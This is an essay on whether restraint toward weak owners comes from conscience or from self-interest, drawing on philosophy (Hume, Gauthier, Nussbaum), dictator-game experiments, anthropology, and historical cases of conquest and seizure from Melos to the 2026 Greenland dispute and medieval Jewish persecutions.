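Real people have several motives at once, but we can still learn more from one unusual case than from many ordinary ones. Suppose a farmer leaves the widow next door alone, and kindness and fear seem equally likely reasons. Another quiet year doesn't change those odds, because we would expect one in either case. Then he gets a chance to move her boundary stones without anyone finding out. Suppose a kind farmer would refuse nine times in ten and a frightened one three times in ten. If he leaves the stones in place, the chance that he is kind rises from 50 to 75 percent.

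### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a case in which fear could not explain restraint. A rational species lives among humans but is too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us regret provoking it. Hume thought common humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us. They would have no property rights and would keep what they held only as long as we let them.

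This follows from Hume's view that property exists because everyone benefits from respecting each other's possessions when goods are scarce and generosity is limited. Nobody needs such a rule for air, and the survivors of a shipwreck may ignore it. Humans would not need it with creatures that could never hurt them, since humans would lose nothing by breaking it.

Gentle treatment protects an owner much less than respect for their property does. A kind master could take a creature's estate and still give the creature a warm cottage and regular meals. Likewise, Americans who felt sorry for Alaskans could seize their trillion dollars and pay each of them a pension. At $20,000 a year, the pensions would cost about $15 billion, less than a third of the $50 billion the seized wealth could earn annually at 5 percent.

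Hume compared the creatures to animals, but he also had humans in mind. Europeans, he wrote, had imagined themselves just as far above the native peoples of America and had abandoned both humanity and justice in dealing with them. By his account, then, they neither treated them gently nor respected their property. He added that men in many countries kept women from owning anything, although women could often charm individual men into siding with them. A weak owner may therefore be safer than Hume's creatures if some of the strong support her.

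### The warning from Melos

The people of Melos, a small Aegean island, were colonists from Sparta who, unlike the other islanders, had refused to join the Athenian empire. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents what followed in 416 BC as a debate, in which the Melians tried to convince the much stronger Athens that it had reason to be afraid. The Athenian envoys told them not to bother with arguments about justice, saying that justice mattered only when neither side could overpower the other. Otherwise, they said, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

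The envoys offered to let Melos keep its land if it became a subject ally and paid tribute, which is roughly the bargain a stationary bandit offers. By Thucydides' count, they had 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers with them, so they could expect to win if the Melians refused.

The Athenian envoys would discuss only interests, so the Melians defended fairness as an interest. In Thucydides' version, they made the precedent argument that Athens should not destroy a protection everyone shared, the freedom of people in danger to appeal to what is right. If Athens ever fell, they said, its enemies would take the heaviest revenge. The envoys replied that Athens would take that risk. They worried more about the islands Athens already ruled through fear, where sparing Melos could also set a dangerous precedent by making Athens look weak.

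The Melians refused the terms but surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to the island.

Athens lost its fleet in 405 BC. The historian Xenophon writes that nobody in the city slept the night the news came, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens. Sparta refused, saying it would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece against the Persians. But the Spartans may also have wanted Athens to survive as a check on Thebes, so self-interest could also explain their mercy.

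The Melians were right about the danger, but it came eleven years later. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a loss eleven years away counts for less than a third as much as an immediate one, and in 416 nobody could be sure the loss would come. Thucydides was in exile at the time and composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of which arguments Greeks knew than of what the envoys thought.

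### Justice as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest, properly understood, leads to morality. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that moral rules are the limits that rational people would accept in a bargain that benefits each of them. He also argued that a rational person would keep the bargain even when he could get away with breaking it, as long as the people he deals with are likely to keep it too.

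Suppose two neighbours each get 2 if both keep a promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, he gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Half the population are cheats, who always break promises. The rest are keepers, who keep promises only to people they take for keepers. If two keepers recognise each other 80 percent of the time, and a keeper mistakes a cheat for a keeper 20 percent of the time, keepers average 1.3 and cheats 1.2. Keepers do better because other keepers can usually tell who they are. But if keepers mistake cheats for keepers 40 percent of the time, keepers average 1.2 and cheats 1.4.

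Gauthier's theory makes moral restraint harder to tell from self-interest. Someone who keeps his promises might leave a neighbour's money alone even when nobody would find out, because being that kind of person benefits him overall. But it benefits him only if his neighbours have something to offer him. If he could take 3 from someone who could never refuse him, he would gain more by taking it than by keeping a promise to her, which would get him at most 2.

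Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He made an exception for the old, who he thought had already earned their care by working. But a younger person who thinks only of herself has no reason to care for them in return for past work, unless she expects a later generation to do the same for her.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objected to the tradition that treats justice as a bargain for mutual advantage between people of roughly equal power. She argued that such a bargain leaves out the people who need justice most when the others decide on the rules. The others may be charitable to them later, but that treats what they are owed as optional. Nussbaum based justice on human dignity instead. She held that every person is entitled to a set of basic capabilities, including the ability to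 hold property, whether or not anyone gains by providing them.

Nussbaum's argument is about what people owe each other. Even if she is right, Hume and Gauthier could still be right about how the strong will behave. In many countries, a man who has never been able to speak or work can inherit a house, and a court will stop his neighbours from taking it. Nussbaum's kind of justice could explain this, but so could self-interest, because he usually has relatives who vote and can hire lawyers, and any couple might have a child like him.

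### Games in which players can take

Experimenters can remove some of these other motives. In the dictator game, one player divides money with a stranger who has no say and cannot retaliate. Usually, more than 60 percent of dictators give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) tested whether dictators would still give if they could also take money from the stranger.

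List recruited students at the University of Maryland and paired each dictator with a stranger in another room. Both received $5, and the dictator received $5 more. Some dictators could only give, some could also take $1, and some could also take up to $5. In the last version, all the students first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, for which dictators earned $10 and the others $5.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average result for the stranger |
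|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gained $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Lost $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, all of it earned | 47 | 6% | Lost $1.00 |

When the money was earned, 66 percent of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took, and 13 took. The averages imply that those 13 took about $4 each, so the students willing to take from a stranger mostly took a lot.

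A dictator who gave $2 out of concern for the stranger should still have given $2 when she could also take. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found a similar change in an experiment run before List's, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. List suggests that the worst available option affects what people regard as decent. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice for a dictator who can only give, but one who could have taken the stranger's money can keep everything and still think well of herself. Similarly, a political plan to take half of a group's property might look moderate beside a plan to take it all.

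Later work supports List's main result. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, reanalysed a large collection of studies and found that people give significantly less when they can also take. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, repeated the experiment online with Danish adults aged 21 to 84. The share who gave fell from 74 to 34 percent when participants could also take.

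In a Danish experiment, however, earning the money made no difference. Cappelen and colleagues had each player earn 150 kroner by counting coloured squares, then provisionally gave the dictator 200 of the combined 300 kroner and the stranger 100. The dictator therefore began with 50 kroner that the stranger had earned, whereas List's students began with exactly what they had earned. That may explain the different results, since Danish dictators had little reason to think that leaving the division alone respected what each player had earned.

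*Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 studies of a different design, in which all the money starts with the stranger and the dictator decides how much to take. Dictators left the stranger 35.5 percent on average, compared with the 27.5 percent they gave in matching games where they started with the money. Flage also found that dictators took less when the stranger had earned the money. People seem somewhat reluctant to take what belongs to someone else, but the dictators still took most of the money.

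A modest reluctance could matter a great deal in a vote. If List's 47 dictators with earned money had voted the way they played, a proposal to rob the strangers would have lost by 34 to 13. With unearned money, it would have passed, because more than half of the dictators took at least $4.

### Small sums and witnesses

Five dollars is a poor test of conscience because a student can give up that much, about the price of a sandwich, to feel honest. List found that nearly twice as many dictators took the full amount when the limit was $5 as when it was $1, so some people who would refuse to steal a dollar would steal five. Flage reports that dictators take less when the money is imaginary, which suggests that people asked about a large seizure would overstate their scruples.

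Seizing Alaska would bring each American $2,900, or 580 times the most that a dictator in List's experiment could take. But it would cost each Alaskan about $1.35 million, and someone who would take $5 from a stranger may well refuse to ruin one. The experiments pair one taker with one victim, whereas about 460 Americans would share the guilt for each Alaskan. Nobody has shown how moral restraint changes when so many people share responsibility for such a large harm.

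People who know they are in an experiment may also behave better than usual. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a study in which 60 people who did not know researchers were watching received gambling chips and could share them with someone nearby. None did. But keeping a windfall is different from robbery, and the participants had no chance to take anything.

In the Danish experiment, the players were anonymous to each other and to the experimenters, and dictators could take 100 kroner, or about $17. The average dictator took 21 kroner, and at least half took nothing. These results count against List's suspicion that nearly everyone would take the whole $5 if they were fully anonymous. But the players still knew they were in a study, and $17 is not much money in Denmark.

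### What a hunter may keep

Students and Danish adults have grown up with police, banks and title deeds, but the anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied reports on people who had none of these. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that nomadic hunter-gatherers stay equal because the rest of the band acts together against anyone who tries to rise above it. Band members expect a successful hunter to share a large animal with everyone. They mock him if he boasts or hoards meat, and if he keeps trying to dominate them, they may shun him, drive him out or even kill him.

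Boehm later retold the story of Cephu, a Mbuti man in the Congo forest whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull knew in the 1950s. The Mbuti hunted by driving animals into a line of nets. Cephu secretly set his net in front of the others and caught animals that would have reached theirs. When the band found out, they insulted him, threatened to expel him, and then took the meat from his huts, including what was in the cooking pots.

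Boehm's evidence that good hunters cannot keep what they kill suggests that people have to learn to respect large private holdings, rather than being born with that respect. Meat is an unusual kind of wealth, though. A family cannot eat a whole antelope before it spoils, so the hunter gives up little by sharing it. Hunter-gatherers also commonly treat tools and ornaments as personal property, so people may need much less teaching to respect small possessions than large ones.

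Other anthropologists doubt that the sharing is moral. Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed in 1984 that much of it is "tolerated theft". A hungry man will fight harder for a piece of meat than a hunter who has already eaten, so the hunter lets him take it. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that many early hunter-gatherers may not have lived in small, equal bands. They pointed to settled fishing societies such as those of the Pacific Northwest, where nobles inherited wealth and owned slaves. If they are right, levelling is no more natural than accepting large fortunes, and people may learn one or the other depending on whether they can store and defend their food.

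### People whom nobody would miss

The motives for restraint are easiest to separate when a group dislikes the owners, could rob them safely, and would gain enough to make it worth the trouble. Kindness is then not what holds the group back. The group also has little to fear if the owners have no protector and a clear dividing line sets them apart. If the group still refuses when the law would allow the robbery, its members probably believe that robbery is wrong whoever the victim is.

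Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch, in *Ingroup Love Drives Ingroup Bias Within Natural Groups*, ran a test close to this one with 192 men from three groups in Ethiopia. The Nyangatom and the Daasanach are enemy herding groups that have long raided each other. The Highlanders are mostly recent migrants who get along with both. Three players each received 10 tokens, which the experimenters later exchanged for money. If two players agreed to take the third's tokens, they had 15 each and he had none.

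Each man made four such decisions, knowing only which groups the others came from. When the victim was an outsider, 96.6 percent chose to take his tokens, compared with 40.1 percent when he came from their own group.

| Whom the man would rob | All | Highlanders | Nyangatom and Daasanach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 27% | 44% | 21% |
| Anyone, but not his own people with an outsider's help | 19% | 21% | 18% |
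| Only outsiders | 43% | 27% | 49% |
| Nobody | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Some other pattern | 10% | 6% | 12% |

Only two of the 192 men refused every time. Nearly all the men would take from a stranger they had no hatred for, and his being an outsider was enough. Doğan and colleagues therefore could not find out whether hatred would have made them take more.

In similar experiments without obvious groups, about half of Western players choose the fair outcome, about as often as the Ethiopian men spared their own people. Doğan and colleagues suggest that the Western players may think of strangers as part of one large group. If so, their restraint depends on whom they count as members, which can change. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2018), in *Giving to versus Taking from In- and Out-Group Members*, also found that loyalty matters. People paired with someone from their own group were more generous when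 they could take that person's money than when they could give their own, but without an obvious group identity they were slightly less generous.

The Ethiopian result probably overstates how readily people would seize a house or a herd. The victims had not earned their tokens, and each man could tell himself his partner shared the blame. The sums were also small, so a victim lost little that he had counted on.

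Historical cases involve larger prizes and real hatred, and in many of them majorities robbed minorities they despised. The most useful cases are those in which a hated minority loses its protector, such as a foreign garrison, while the majority's feelings stay the same. If the majority begins seizing property within months of the garrison's departure, the garrison had probably been preventing it. Conscience probably has something to do with it if the minority still has its farms and shops twenty years later.

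## Why most small countries are left alone

About forty of the 193 members of the United Nations have fewer than a million people, and nearly all of them run their own affairs without any serious threat of invasion. This is surprising because small countries seem more exposed than small minorities within a country. There is no world government to send police to help them, as a national government can when a family is robbed by its neighbours, and most people feel less loyalty to foreigners than to their fellow citizens.

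A country can lose its independence without its people losing their property. When Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, it confiscated the king's fortune, but Hanoverian farmers kept their farms. A state that takes over a whole country is usually after its territory, its tax revenue and whatever its government owns.

### How often countries disappear

Half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal writes in *State Death*. She counted 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 died, about three quarters of them violently. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, even if its borders stay the same. Her count starts too late to include the small German states that larger ones abolished in 1803.

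Before 1945 a state disappeared about once every three years, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. If 65 states existed at a time and three quarters of the disappearances were violent, each state had about a one in 260 chance of disappearing violently in any year, or 32 percent over a century. Since 1945 there have been about 150 states on average, and most of those that disappeared did so peacefully, as when the two Yemens united and Czechoslovakia split. Even if ten had disappeared violently, the risk would be only about one in 1,200 a year, or 8 percent over a century.

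These rates are a poor guide to the very smallest countries. Lists like Fazal's mostly leave out nineteenth-century states with fewer than half a million people, and Liechtenstein joined the United Nations only in 1990 and Monaco in 1993.

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, looked at borders rather than whole states. Before 1945, about 80 percent of wars over territory ended with land changing hands, but since then only about 30 percent have. Zacher thinks this share fell because governments have come to accept a rule against changing borders by force, which he calls the territorial integrity norm. He thinks they support it partly because they believe it is right and partly because it serves their interests.

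Other research suggests that conquest has changed more than it has declined. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, compiled data on attempts to take territory of any size. He agrees that attempts to conquer entire countries became rare, but finds that attempts to take parts of countries remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Attackers now more often seize a small area and hope that the victim will not fight for it. In 1995, for example, the Philippines discovered that China had put up buildings on Mischief Reef, where the Philippines had no soldiers and nobody lived.

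Much of the disagreement disappears once one sees which events each researcher would count.

| Event | Fazal: did a state die? | Zacher: did a war move a border? | Altman: did anyone try to take territory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey occupies northern Cyprus, 1974 | No | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| Iraq annexes Kuwait, 1990 | Yes | No, because Iraq had to leave | Yes |
| China occupies Mischief Reef, 1995 | No | No | Yes |
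| The United States occupies Iraq, 2003 | Yes | No | No |

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal explains that she counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths even though the United States wanted to replace their governments, not take their land. Her figures are more useful for judging the risk that a small country will disappear, while Altman's are more useful to someone who owns a house near a disputed border.

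Even land of little value can be seized. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the material value of land nor the ethnicity of its inhabitants explains most of the seizures since 1945. They think that people more often seize land to be seen doing so, and that many of these attempts start with military officers who want to advance their careers. An officer can therefore gain from taking land of little value even if his country loses by it.

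Fazal attributes the decline in state deaths partly to the norm against conquest. The timing supports her, but nuclear weapons, American military power and foreign trade also became much more important after 1945, so they may explain some of what she attributes to the norm. Goettlich, in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, also disputes the 1945 date and examines nineteenth-century empires that held back from conquest. In China, European governments often found it easier to demand ports and trading privileges than to rule the country. A weak country could therefore keep its borders while stronger countries took much of what lay inside them.

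### Whether conquest pays

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial country. He was disputing the idea that a country might be safe simply because it is worth less to a conqueror than to the people who live there. Factories and railways are hard to hide, and most people depend on wages and rations that an occupier can cut off. A modern country also has an efficient tax office. French officials kept collecting taxes under German occupation during the Second World War, and Germany took more than a third of French output in both 1941 and 1942.

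Resistance can fail for the same reason. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, in 1923, the German government told the miners and railwaymen there to stop work and printed money to pay them. The currency collapsed within months, and the government called off the resistance that autumn.

Stephen Brooks argued in 1999, in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, that advanced economies had become much harder for an occupier to exploit. A factory may now make only one part of a product, with the other parts coming from several countries, so an occupier who seizes the factory cannot make the whole product. Foreign companies can stop investing, and skilled people produce fewer new ideas under close supervision.

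Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year. In both, farms, shops and other ordinary businesses account for 40, which falls to 30 under occupation. The remaining 60 comes from oil in one country and from banking and software in the other. Occupation reduces oil income only to 55, but reduces banking and software income to 10 because many staff emigrate and most foreign customers leave. If the occupier takes half of what is left and spends 25 on troops, it gains 17.5 a year from the oil country and loses 5 a year in the other.

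Liberman and Brooks could therefore both be right about different countries. Germany in 1940 could use French coal, wheat and steel much as France had. A conqueror of Luxembourg today would gain mostly offices, whose clients could move their money before the troops arrived. But Brooks's argument applies only to conquerors who want income. A ruler could still have reason to seize a country for its harbours, its oil or his own prestige.

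### Monaco

Monaco has about 38,000 people on two square kilometres of the Mediterranean coast, and France surrounds it on land. In 1861 its prince gave up his claim to the towns of Menton and Roquebrune, which made up about 95 percent of his territory but had broken away from him in 1848. France paid him 4 million francs. In a treaty of 1918, France promised to defend Monaco's independence, and Monaco promised to exercise it in line with French political, military and economic interests.

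Monaco charged its residents no income tax, so French people and companies moved there to avoid French taxes. President Charles de Gaulle demanded that Prince Rainier III tax them. When the prince refused, French customs officers began stopping traffic at the border on the night of 12 October 1962. Rainier could not hold out for long because nearly everything Monaco used came through France.

In May 1963 Monaco agreed that French citizens living there would pay French income tax unless they had already lived there for five years when the border controls began. Monaco also began to tax the profits of companies that did more than a quarter of their business elsewhere. France got part of what it wanted through pressure, without sending an army.

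France has the power to take Monaco but has chosen not to, and it is less clear whether Monaco would be worth taking. Monaco produces about €9 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of what France produces, and many of its rich residents live there for the tax rules and might leave if France annexed it. If half of Monaco's economy disappeared and France collected 45 percent of the rest, the revenue would be about €2 billion a year, or €30 for each person in France. France would also have to pay for Monaco's schools, police and hospitals. It already gets some of this revenue by taxing French citizens who live in Monaco, while Monaco pays for those services.

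### Liechtenstein

Liechtenstein disbanded its army in 1868. It shares a customs area with Switzerland under a 1923 treaty and uses the Swiss franc. In 2007 about 170 Swiss soldiers on a night exercise marched into Liechtenstein by mistake, and the authorities there learned of it only when Switzerland told them.

Switzerland therefore has the power to take Liechtenstein, but it would gain little. Liechtenstein's yearly output is less than one percent of Switzerland's. Much of it comes from specialised factories, such as the toolmaker Hilti's, and from banks and trusts whose foreign clients could move their money. More than half of Liechtenstein's workers live in neighbouring countries, so those countries already share in the wages. Swiss companies can already sell there freely. Annexing Liechtenstein would bring Switzerland some taxes, but also 40,000 resentful citizens who could vote.

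Larger countries did want the tax that their own citizens were avoiding through Liechtenstein. In 2008, news broke that German intelligence had paid an informant several million euros for stolen records of bank clients. German tax investigators raided some of those clients, and other governments also used the records. In 2009, Liechtenstein agreed to exchange tax information under international rules. As with Monaco, larger countries pursued the gains they could get with little effort.

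Nazi Germany was a more dangerous neighbour than Switzerland. It reached Liechtenstein's border when it annexed Austria in March 1938. A year later, local Nazis attempted a coup to give German troops an excuse to march in, but few people joined them and Hitler sent no troops. His record elsewhere makes it very unlikely that law or conscience held him back. He had occupied Prague nine days before the coup attempt and may have thought that a poor farming valley was not worth alarming the Swiss.

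In 1945 Czechoslovakia confiscated the princely family's estates on its territory, which covered about 1,600 square kilometres, ten times the area of Liechtenstein. The family's land abroad was well worth taking, even though Liechtenstein itself was too poor to be worth conquering. Czechoslovakia treated the family as Germans, although Liechtenstein had been neutral in the war. Liechtenstein has tried ever since to get the estates back or win compensation, without success.

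### Kuwait, Goa, Sikkim and Hawaii

Brooks's argument leaves out wealth like Kuwait's oil, which a conqueror could go on pumping even if most of the inhabitants fled. In 1990 Kuwait held nearly a tenth of the world's known oil. Iraq was deep in debt after eight years of war with Iran, and owed Kuwait about $14 billion. The Iraqi dictator, Saddam Hussein, invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and announced its annexation six days later.

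The UN Security Council demanded an Iraqi withdrawal on the day of the invasion. The United States then organised a coalition of more than thirty countries, which drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, of which other countries, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid nearly nine tenths. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left. Iraq paid $52.4 billion in compensation and did not finish until 2022, so the seizure left it far poorer than repaying Kuwait would have.

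Goa, on the west coast of India, was a Portuguese colony rather than a country. India tried for years to persuade Portugal to give it up, then invaded in December 1961 and took it in two days. The Portuguese dictator, António Salazar, had ordered the garrison to fight to the death, but the governor surrendered. Seven of the eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution calling on India to withdraw, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Portugal belonged to NATO, but the members had promised to defend each other only in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic area. Most Goans kept their land and houses and became Indian citizens.

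Sikkim was a Himalayan kingdom between India and China. A 1950 treaty gave India control of its defence and foreign policy. Many of Sikkim's people were of Nepali descent and resented the royal family's privileges, and a party that wanted closer ties with India easily won the 1974 election. In April 1975 Indian soldiers disarmed the palace guard. Five days later, about 97 percent of voters chose to abolish the monarchy and join India, according to the official count. China protested and refused to recognise the annexation for decades, but it did not intervene.

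Some of the people who seized Hawaii already lived there. In January 1893 a group of businessmen, mostly of American or European descent, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani. The American minister in Honolulu had 162 sailors and marines land from a warship and quickly recognised the new government. President Grover Cleveland concluded that the United States had wronged the queen. He refused to annex the islands but would not use troops to restore her to the throne.

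Cleveland's moral objections delayed annexation by only five years. The new rulers waited for another president, and in 1898, under William McKinley, the United States annexed Hawaii. It took over about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land, more than two fifths of the islands, without paying the queen or the Native Hawaiians.

| Place | Legal standing | What outsiders stood to lose | Result |
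|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Member of the United Nations | Iraq would control about a fifth of the world's oil and could threaten Saudi Arabia | A coalition restored it within seven months |
| Goa | Portuguese colony | Very little | India kept it |
| Sikkim | Indian protectorate | China lost a buffer on its border | India kept it |
| Hawaii | Independent kingdom | Britain and Japan lost some influence in the Pacific | The United States kept it |

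Kuwait's legal standing made it easier to organise a rescue, because countries that agreed on little else could agree that one UN member may not annex another. But Hawaii had treaties with the main powers and still lost its independence. Outsiders rescued Kuwait mainly because they had a great deal to lose and could defeat Iraq without unacceptable losses. India would have been much harder to fight over Goa, and few governments outside Europe wanted to help Portugal keep a colony. Timing also helped Kuwait, because a few years earlier the Soviet Union, which had armed Iraq, might well have used its veto.

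### The American demand for Greenland

Greenland has about 57,000 people and governs itself in most matters, but Denmark handles its defence and foreign policy. In December 2024 President-elect Donald Trump said that American "ownership and control" of the island was an absolute necessity, and the next month he refused to rule out using military or economic force to get it. He argued that Denmark could not protect the island from Russia and China.

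Earlier American governments had wanted Danish territory too. Brookings' *What follows President Trump's decision to step back* (2026) reports that the United States bought the Danish West Indies, now the US Virgin Islands, for $25 million in gold after Secretary of State Robert Lansing threatened to occupy them. In 1946 President Harry Truman offered $100 million for Greenland. Denmark refused, but in 1951 it signed an agreement that let the United States build bases there with almost no restrictions. The United States once had about fifty military installations in Greenland and now has one base, so it uses only a fraction of the rights it already has.

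The crisis peaked in January 2026. The Fiscal Times' *Trump Ratchets Up Threats to Take Over Greenland, Shatter US Alliances* (2026) reports that Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on Denmark and seven other European countries, which would rise to 25 percent if nobody had agreed to sell him Greenland by 1 June. European leaders considered tariffs of their own and an EU measure, known as the "trade bazooka", that could keep American companies out of European markets. Denmark and several allies also sent soldiers to Greenland. These soldiers could not have defeated an American invasion, but an invader would have had to fight troops from several NATO countries. In one poll, 73 percent of Americans opposed an invasion and only 8 percent supported it.

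On 21 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that American forces would be "frankly unstoppable" but that he would not use them (Fortune 2026). Hours later he dropped the tariffs and announced the outline of a deal. According to AP, American share prices had fallen the day before by the most since October. They then rose by 1.2 percent, recovering about half of that loss.

That suggests a fall of roughly 2 percent. The companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, were worth about $60 trillion, so their owners lost around $1.2 trillion on paper in a day, more than Assadi's estimate of Alaska's entire wealth. Some of this loss reflected what investors expected from the tariffs rather than the threat to Greenland itself, and share prices can recover within a week. But Trump could see the loss immediately, unlike the slow loss of trust that usually follows a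 seizure.

Brookings concludes that the share prices and the prospect of European retaliation probably both persuaded Trump to step back. Max Bergmann of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expected European leaders to conclude that standing firm had worked. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council thought the threat had always looked like a bluff, and one that might have succeeded. If he is right, we can learn little about restraint from the case, because Trump never meant to carry out the threat. However, administration officials told NBC News that Trump had asked the top US general for military options before deciding against an invasion, so he had at least considered one.

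Trump's threats also did damage that share prices don't measure. AP reports that they led the prime minister of Canada to propose that smaller countries unite against aggressive superpowers. Canada had good reason to fear being next because Trump had talked of annexing it too, although it was not one of the eight countries he had threatened with tariffs over Greenland.

Trump, the Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen and the Greenlandic prime minister Jens-Frederik Nielsen signed an agreement on 22 September 2026. Its text, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs), reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base and add two defence areas, at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It can propose others, but the parties have to agree on the details. If they don't agree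 within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

The agreement has no end date and bars countries outside NATO from stationing forces in Greenland. An independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take on Denmark's obligations, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). Sutherland's *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (2026) reports that Trump claimed the deal gives the United States "permanent control" over security there. Danish analysts quoted in Axadle's *Macron Says US-Greenland Deal Reaffirms Danish Sovereignty* replied that he got far less than he first wanted, since the 1951 agreement already let the United States increase its forces.

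Greenland's parliament approved the security agreement with Denmark and the United States on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, as Báo Quảng Ninh's *Greenland thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Đan Mạch và Mỹ* (2026) reports. Denmark's parliament then ratified it by 109 votes to none. Gândul's *Parlamentul Danemarcei a ratificat un acord de securitate* quotes the Copenhagen political scientist Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, who expects the United States to use the treaty to ask for more influence over security policy and some of the mining.

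Greenland's position now resembles Monaco's after 1963. In each case, a much stronger country made threats, accepted part of what it had demanded, and left the smaller country's government in place. But France has since left Monaco alone for more than sixty years, whereas the American agreement is new, and in July 2026 Trump was still saying that the United States should control Greenland.

### Norm, alliance, low value or rivalry

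The territorial integrity norm did not restrain Trump directly. In January 2026 he told reporters that he did not need international law and that only his own morality could stop him. The norm may still have made Greenland harder to take, because European governments already agreed that seizing an ally's territory was unacceptable and did not have to argue about where to draw the line. In Weingast's terms, the norm gave them a focal point. Governments that break the norm often try to appear to comply, as India did with the vote in Sikkim.

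Even so, a norm against conquest protects countries only as far as other countries are willing to enforce it. When Russia tried to conquer Ukraine in 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the invasion, but none sent an army to fight it. Fazal warned in *The Return of Conquest?* that the war might encourage more attempts to absorb other countries by force.

Alliances offer stronger protection, but mainly against outsiders. NATO deters Russia from attacking Estonia, but nobody could count on it to defeat an American attack on Greenland. It still protected Greenland, because the United States had something to lose by attacking. American bases, arms sales and influence across Europe depend on the alliance, and all of them were worth more to the United States than owning an island where its troops could already operate freely.

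Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die, because neither rival can trust the other to leave them alone. In her account, rivalry endangers the country in between, even though each rival would want to keep it from the other.

Suppose seizing a small country that lies between two rivals would bring either rival gains of 2 and losses of 4, so neither would want it for its own sake. But if one rival took it, the other would lose 6 in security. Each then does better to seize it first if it believes the other has more than a one in three chance of doing so. Poland, Korea and Estonia all lost their independence while lying between stronger rivals. Liechtenstein is safer because its neighbors, Switzerland and Austria, have no such rivalry.

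An invader's rival can save a small country if the rival can get there in time and doesn't want to keep the country for itself. A British naval officer seized Hawaii in 1843, but his admiral gave it back after five months, and Britain and France then promised each other not to take it. That arrangement lasted while no other power had a stronger interest in the islands. By the 1890s the United States had one, and neither Britain nor France would fight over them.

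Having little value to a conqueror is probably enough to protect most of the smallest countries. Nauru, Tuvalu and Liechtenstein have no armies, but a conqueror would get back little more than the cost of governing them. Countries that would be worth conquering tend not to rely on the norm against conquest and their neighbours' goodwill alone. Kuwait has hosted American troops since 1991, and Qatar has the largest American base in the Middle East. Brunei, a small oil state on Borneo, pays Britain to keep a battalion of Gurkhas, soldiers recruited in Nepal, near its oil fields.

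## Groups and towns that were seized

A list of small states that are still independent leaves out the ones that lost their independence. In 1800 it would have included about fifty free cities in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German states under an elected emperor. Many had governed themselves for five centuries, although a large army could have taken any of them in weeks. By the end of 1803 only six were still free cities.

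To judge how safe the weak are, one has to count the years in which they were left alone as well as the years in which they were attacked. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama did this in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* for Jewish communities in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They used an encyclopedia to work out when each city had Jewish residents and when they were expelled or attacked, and found 821 expulsions and 545 pogroms (outbreaks of mob violence).

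In an average five-year period, about 2.2 percent of the communities suffered one or the other. At that rate, if each period were independent of the last, 36 percent of them would have suffered at least once within a century. Someone who observed them for only five years might have thought them safe, because so few would have been harmed in that time.

### Bad harvests and weak rulers

Medieval rulers often invited Jews to settle. Because the Church condemned Christians who lent at interest, many Jews became moneylenders, and kings protected them in return for the right to tax them at will. People at the time compared these moneylenders to sponges that soaked up money from borrowers until the king squeezed it out. The king acted as Olson's stationary bandit toward one small group of subjects.

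Anderson and colleagues argue that this bargain tended to break down after poor harvests. Hungry people rebelled, and a weak king might be unable to stop them from attacking Jews. If he expected an attack, he had a reason to take the Jews' property before a mob did. He might also need the money because his revenue from other taxes had fallen.

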